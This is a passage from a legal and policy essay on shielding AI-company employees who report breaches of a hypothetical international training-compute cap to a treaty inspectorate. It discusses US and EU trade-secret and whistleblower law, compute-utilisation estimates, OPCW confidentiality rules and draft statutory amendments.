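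The employee must also be sure that the statement is true, since misreading one utilisation figure could lead to a false accusation. Koivula and Koch describe an AIWI service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders ask experts questions anonymously without disclosing confidential information. The employee could ask in general terms how to calculate a training total from a cluster's logs. They should not include the company's figures, because the US immunity would not cover disclosing them to AIWI, which is neither an attorney nor a government official.

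### How little the employee needs to send

A statement without evidence is easy to ignore, so adding the total of 1.6 × 10²⁶ makes it much more useful. Suppose the inspectorate already knows from the company's filings that 50,000 chips ran for 90 days. The declared total would then imply about 21% utilisation, and the employee's total about 40%. Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly achieve around 50% when training models, so the employee's total is quite normal, while the company's would mean that it ran an expensive cluster very inefficiently. The inspectorate can work this out without seeing the run configuration.

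This is a good reason to investigate but does not prove a breach, because some clusters run badly. The inspectorate would have to ask the company for its logs, which could prove the breach if they confirmed the total and showed a single run.

A treaty could reduce the need for employees to disclose the utilisation figure. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could assume a high utilisation rate and require the company to account for all the computing that rate implies. At 50%, the company would have to account for about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, more than twice what it declared. But an honest company with an inefficient cluster might be unable to account for operations it never ran.

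The rule also affects how much an employee must reveal. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside monitored facilities. To report an unmonitored data centre under that rule, an employee would need to give little more than its address.

The total can also be checked from the model instead of the chips. *Training compute thresholds*, a collection of studies for the EU, calls this the parameter-based method. For a simple language model, the usual approximation is

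total operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of text the model trains on. A model with 10¹² parameters and 2.6 × 10¹³ tokens would give 1.56 × 10²⁶ operations, which matches the logs. But this method would reveal the size of the model and its training data, which competitors would very much like to know. It is also less reliable for models with complex designs. The employee should normally prefer the hardware figures, especially if the inspectorate already has some of them.

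If the recipient can demand documents, the employee may need to send even less. The EU's guidelines require companies to notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations and to keep records of how they estimated their compute, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. The true and declared totals are both above that threshold, so the employee could tell the AI Office which estimate to question and let it obtain the records from the company.

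The company might alter its records before anyone asks for them. The employee could guard against this by sending a cryptographic hash of the log, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits them. The hash reveals almost nothing about the contents of a large log. If the inspectorate later obtained the log, it could recalculate the hash and compare the two. A match would show that the file had not changed since the employee calculated the first hash, but not that it was accurate to begin with. Exporting the same data in a different format also changes the hash, so a mismatch would not prove tampering.

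Baker and colleagues propose a similar balance for formal whistleblower programmes. Employees could describe a possible violation in general terms and give inspectors leads, but could not transfer models, data or code outside a system that keeps them confidential. This limit works well if inspectors can follow up the leads. If the company's home state can refuse them entry, a lead may achieve nothing, and the employee has a stronger reason to provide evidence that is convincing by itself.

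For an American employee, more convincing evidence also brings more legal risk, because nothing reliably protects even a one-page extract from the logs if it is sent to the inspectorate. A lawyer might therefore suggest giving the extract to a US agency, a disclosure the immunity covers, and telling the inspectorate only that it should ask the US government about the company's utilisation figures. The inspectorate would then know what to request, and the agency would find it harder to claim that it had no evidence. The company could still sue over the confidentiality agreement, and might argue that the report to the agency was not made "solely" to report a violation.

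## How a treaty or statute could extend the protection

Employees would not need such workarounds if the law protected reports sent straight to the inspectorate. In the United States, Congress could provide most of this protection by adding one recipient to the list of those to whom employees may disclose trade secrets. In Europe, one national statute might be enough to protect employees in that country. It would be harder to persuade governments that an international body can keep the secrets it receives.

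### A clause in the treaty

The treaty should protect informants expressly, which the 1972 agreement in Adams's case did not. It could do so with a clause like this:

*No Party shall impose civil or criminal liability on an individual for giving the Inspectorate, in confidence, information that the individual reasonably believes is necessary to reveal a breach of this Treaty.*

The word "criminal" matters because Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive blocks only civil remedies. The "reasonably believes" standard would protect an employee who checks the logs carefully and still misreads the utilisation figure. The "necessary" requirement would leave disclosure of the records of crashes and abandoned settings unprotected.

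An American employee could not safely rely on this clause alone. After *Medellin*, a judge might treat it as a promise that the United States would change its law later, so Congress should enact the protection as well. The host country must also accept the clause. If the inspectorate is in Geneva but Switzerland has not accepted the clause, an engineer in Zurich who reports to it could still face prosecution under Article 273.

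### Amending the American statute

Congress would need to change the list of recipients, the kind of breach an employee may report, and the crime of economic espionage. Possible wording is as follows:

| Provision | Problem | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| § 1833(b)(1), recipients | The inspectorate's staff are not federal, state or local officials | "or to a designated treaty body" |
| § 1839, definitions | The chapter has no such term | "the Inspectorate established by [the treaty], while a certification of its secrecy rules is in force" |
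| § 1833(b)(1), reportable breaches | The cap may not be domestic law | "or of [the treaty], whether or not a court could enforce it" |
| § 1831, economic espionage | The crime includes copying a secret as well as sending it | "This section does not apply to copying reasonably needed for a disclosure that § 1833(b) protects" |

Naming one body is better than adding "international organisations" in general, because employees would know before sending anything whether the recipient qualified, and judges would not have to assess each organisation's secrecy rules.

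The exception to § 1831 could protect conduct that the immunity may not cover. Adding the inspectorate to the immunity's list would protect the employee's email to Geneva from criminal liability, but it would not clearly protect the download of the logs a week earlier, which § 1831 treats as a separate act. If the employee already knew by then that the treaty's member governments would benefit, prosecutors could charge the download alone.

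Congress should also extend the immunity to claims for breach of contract, so that employees are protected even if their agreements don't repeat it. Paragraph (5), which preserves liability for unlawful access, could stay as it is, so an employee who borrowed a colleague's password would remain liable for that even if the report itself was protected.

### What the AI whistleblower measures leave out

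The American measures written for AI whistleblowers mainly limit what a company may do to the employee's job, and none appears to block a trade-secret claim.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main restriction on the company | Bar on trade-secret claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No retaliation, and no contracts or policies that prevent protected reports | None apparent |
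| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in May 2025, apparently not enacted | No retaliation | None |
| Amendment to the 2026 defence bill | Submitted in June 2026, apparently not enacted | No retaliation | None apparent |

SB 53's limit on contracts could help an employee sued for breaching a confidentiality agreement, but misappropriation is a separate claim. The law also sets a high threshold for reports of danger, which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee might be unable to show that one oversized training run threatened harm on that scale. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) also describes a federal draft that would override state laws on AI model development, including SB 53, for three years.

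The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is broader. It covers violations of federal law and also a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Its remedies for retaliation, including double back pay, resemble those for SEC whistleblowers.

However, the bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and it does not define which disclosures are lawful. Suppose a company may lawfully release a dangerous model, and an employee sends the Attorney General confidential test results about it. The bill covers that report, but the US immunity does not. The company could sue for misappropriation and then argue that, because the disclosure was unlawful, it was also free to dismiss the employee.

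A judge might reject that argument, since it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence providing that any disclosure the bill protects also qualifies for immunity under § 1833(b). Without that sentence, the employee might argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, because the bill forbids a company to "threaten" or "harass" a whistleblower. But that ban applies to the terms and conditions of employment or post-employment, and it is not clear that it covers a lawsuit.

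The bill's listed recipients include the Attorney General, members of Congress and "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", but not the inspectorate. An employee could argue that an inspectorate is a regulatory agency, but after *Small* a court would probably assume that Congress meant an American one. Another part of the bill protects reports of security lapses that could let a "foreign entity" acquire advanced AI, which makes it even less likely that the sponsors meant to protect reports to foreign bodies.

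Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but recommend several additions. They interpret it as preventing a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement after a protected disclosure. They think this comes too late for employees who never report because they believe the agreement binds them. They would therefore forbid companies from impeding reports, as an SEC rule already does for reports to that agency. This would address intimidating contracts but not misappropriation claims.

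They also want the bill to protect disclosures to the public when official channels have failed, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Congress would have to amend § 1833(b) too, because publishing a trade secret is not disclosing it "in confidence". Otherwise, an employee who published the compute logs could be safe from dismissal but still owe the company damages.

The defence bill may be the best chance to make such changes, because Congress passes one every year. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment from Senators Grassley and Coons as nearly identical to the earlier bill. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists it as number 6115, "ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators had not yet considered it but could call it up later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, also has a whistleblower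 section headed "Anti-retaliation protection". A sentence on trade secrets would fit in either the amendment or the draft.

### Amending European law

A member state cannot designate the inspectorate as a competent authority under the Whistleblower Directive, because competent authorities must be national. The EU would have to add a channel to Article 6 for a body created by a treaty that the EU has joined. It would also have to put the treaty's cap into legislation that the Directive covers.

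Adding the new channel to the Whistleblower Directive would do more for employees than amending Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. A report through that channel would be lawful under trade-secret law, and the Whistleblower Directive's release from liability extends to criminal cases. An engineer in Vienna who sent an extract to Geneva would therefore have a defence to a charge under Austria's § 124. Amending Article 5 would probably leave that engineer open to prosecution, because member governments insisted on keeping criminal law out of the Trade Secrets Directive.

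A single country could act sooner. Ireland, for example, could use Article 3(2) of the Trade Secrets Directive to pass a statute allowing anyone to report a suspected treaty breach to the inspectorate. The statute could also exempt the report from Irish criminal law, but it would not protect an employee in Austria or stop the company from suing in California.

An EU directive limits how national authorities may use trade secrets that whistleblowers report, but a directive does not bind an international organisation such as the inspectorate. The EU should therefore recognise the inspectorate only if the treaty imposes an equally strict rule on it.

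### Secrecy under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments have already written such rules for inspectors who visit private businesses. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance at civilian as well as military sites. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the convention, has these main terms:

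- The organisation may require only the minimum information it needs, and inspectors may not record unrelated things they happen to see.
- Staff may see confidential information only if they need it for their work.
- Every staff member signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave. The Annex's general ban on disclosing confidential information continues after employment and has no end date.
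- A government receives at least 30 days' notice before a staff member gains access to confidential information about activities under its jurisdiction.
- The head of the organisation must promptly investigate any breach that a member state alleges. In serious cases, they may waive the staff member's immunity from national courts.

OPCW (1997), the organisation's confidentiality policy, adds a classification system and procedures for releasing information. An AI inspectorate could apply the same principles to the compute logs, so that two or three engineers might see the utilisation figure but member governments would learn only whether the inspectorate had found a breach.

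The Annex would need changes, however, because it is designed for information that governments supply. It treats information as confidential if the state that supplied it requests this, or if disclosure could damage a state or the operation of the convention, but it does not mention damage to a company. OPCW (2008), a supplement for the national officials who prepare declarations, confirms that the state makes the final decision on how to classify what it provides. An AI treaty should instead treat every employee's report as confidential from the moment it arrives.

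The treaty should also give the employee a say in whether their identity is released. The Annex permits the release of any information with the consent of the state "to which the information refers". If a report concerned an American company, this rule could let the US government, rather than the employee, agree to the release.

The Annex offers little to anyone harmed by a leak. It provides that the organisation "shall not be held liable" for breaches by its staff, and its special commission hears disputes between the organisation and member states. Adams could sue the European Commission, but an employee exposed by an inspector under rules like these would have no similar claim unless the treaty added one.

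### The penalties in the American implementing act

When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it was particularly concerned about American companies' secrets, so it began by limiting what they had to reveal. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition relating to low concentrations of Schedules 2 and 3 chemicals*, for example, nobody has to accept a routine inspection because of a substance containing less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical. An AI statute could similarly exempt training runs far below the cap.

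The act also protects the information that companies do reveal. *Confidential Business Information*, a set of rules from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, lists research data, pricing data and other trade secrets as protected. Under 22 U.S.C. § 6744, a US official who wilfully leaks such information, knowing that the law prohibits it, faces up to five years in prison, compared with one year under the general ban in 18 U.S.C. § 1905. Section 6744 also applies to OPCW staff, so a US prosecutor could in principle charge an inspector, subject to the inspector's immunity.

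Section 6744 covers information that the US government received or acquired under the act or the convention, so copying it would leave a gap. If an employee sent logs directly to an inspectorate abroad, the US government might never have had them, and leaking them might not be a crime under the section. An AI version should expressly cover information that the inspectorate receives from individuals.

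The company can also seek compensation under § 6713, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title. Suppose Congress applied the same terms to an AI inspectorate, and an inspector gave the run configuration to a French AI company. The American company would then proceed as follows:

1. It would notify the US government at least a year before suing, and the government would use that year to seek redress through diplomacy and other means.
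2. It would sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims and present initial evidence that an inspector had disclosed its information without authorisation. The government would then have to disprove the claim, and could not rely on sovereign immunity.
3. If the United States lost, it would have to impose sanctions on the inspector for at least ten years, and on the French company too if it had knowingly encouraged the leak.
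4. If the president found persuasive information that the French government had knowingly encouraged the leak, France would face sanctions for at least five years. The president could waive these on national-security grounds.

The United States may suspend the sanctions on anyone who compensates it in full. None of this can make the run configuration secret again, but it would give the company a solvent defendant and give a foreign rival a strong reason not to bribe an inspector. The treaty or statute could easily also give the employee a claim if the inspectorate carelessly revealed their name.

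### Theft disguised as reporting

Companies can reasonably object that more recipients mean more opportunities for theft. An engineer who wanted to join a rival could copy the run configuration, send it to the inspectorate to gain a defence, and keep a second copy. Investigators would find it harder to tell a thief from a whistleblower, because both would start by downloading the same files.

The amended immunity would cover only the report and the copying reasonably needed for it. It would not have helped Ding, who wanted to start a company. An engineer who reported one page and then used it at a rival company would still be liable for that use, as the court's distinction in *Sorensen* suggests. The inspectorate could also issue a dated receipt listing the files it received, which would help an honest employee and make extra copies harder to explain.

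Some theft would still go undetected. But an engineer can already use a report to the SEC as cover for theft, and Menell considered the risk of leaks when he proposed the original immunity. The inspectorate adds to that risk mainly because its staff come from countries whose AI companies would like to see the logs.

### Unequal secrecy among member states

The American penalties work best against people whom American courts can reach. An inspector who returned to a country that refused to extradite or prosecute them would face little more than sanctions and a visa ban. The Annex requires every member state to protect the information it receives, and to explain on request how it does so, but it sets no penalty for a state that fails. One careless member may therefore be enough to expose information that the treaty body and its other members protect.

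Keeping the original logs from member governments would address much of this concern. The OPCW's rules already allow staff to make an inspection report less sensitive before sending it out. Congress could also make the immunity depend on a yearly certification of the inspectorate's secrecy rules. If the certification lapsed, employees who had already reported should keep their protection, since they could not have predicted the lapse.

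This answer does not work for a foreign ministry, which would keep the logs and could pass them to its own companies. Congress would be right to leave foreign governments off the list, at least for records containing trade secrets.

A more serious problem is that employees in some countries might never dare to report. If American engineers could safely report to the treaty body and Chinese engineers could not, the treaty would expose American companies to more scrutiny than their rivals. The United States could make its immunity conditional on equivalent laws elsewhere, but other countries could easily pass such laws, and it would be hard to test whether they worked in practice. Asylum for informants would help a little. Inspectors would still need technical checks in countries where they heard nothing from employees, and should not treat that silence as evidence of compliance.

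### Losing control at home

Governments may also want to check a report before it goes abroad. The employee could be wrong, and a false accusation could damage a treaty that took years to negotiate. The logs might contain defence work that the employee did not recognise. Under the present American list, federal officials can consider these risks before deciding whether to share anything.

A statute could give them that chance without giving them a veto by requiring the employee to report domestically first, then wait before contacting the inspectorate. The length of the wait is critical. In the invented case, the training run crosses the cap on day 58 and ends on day 90. If the employee reported on day 58 and had to wait three months, they could not contact the inspectorate until about day 148, when the company might already be using the model. A two-week wait would end on day 72, with 18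 days of training left.

The employee should be able to skip the wait if they reasonably believe officials are helping the company or would reveal their name. The Whistleblower Directive has a similar exception for public disclosures. The immunity could exclude classified information, provided that employees could report it to an independent official.

Congress could instead leave direct reports to foreign governments and treaty bodies unprotected and require an American agency to forward the evidence. Section 6744 already does something similar for chemical weapons, requiring the government to provide information to the OPCW's staff and other member states "in accordance with the Convention". The SEC, by contrast, may choose whether to share what it has. A duty to forward evidence would preserve more domestic control, but the employee might have no way to enforce it against an agency that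 ignored it.

Section 6744 also usually requires the government to give a company 30 days' notice, and a hearing if the company objects, before disclosing its business information in the national interest. A drafter should not apply this procedure to whistleblowers. It is fair when the company supplied the information, but if an employee supplied it, the company would learn from the notice that someone had reported it and would have a month to look for that person.
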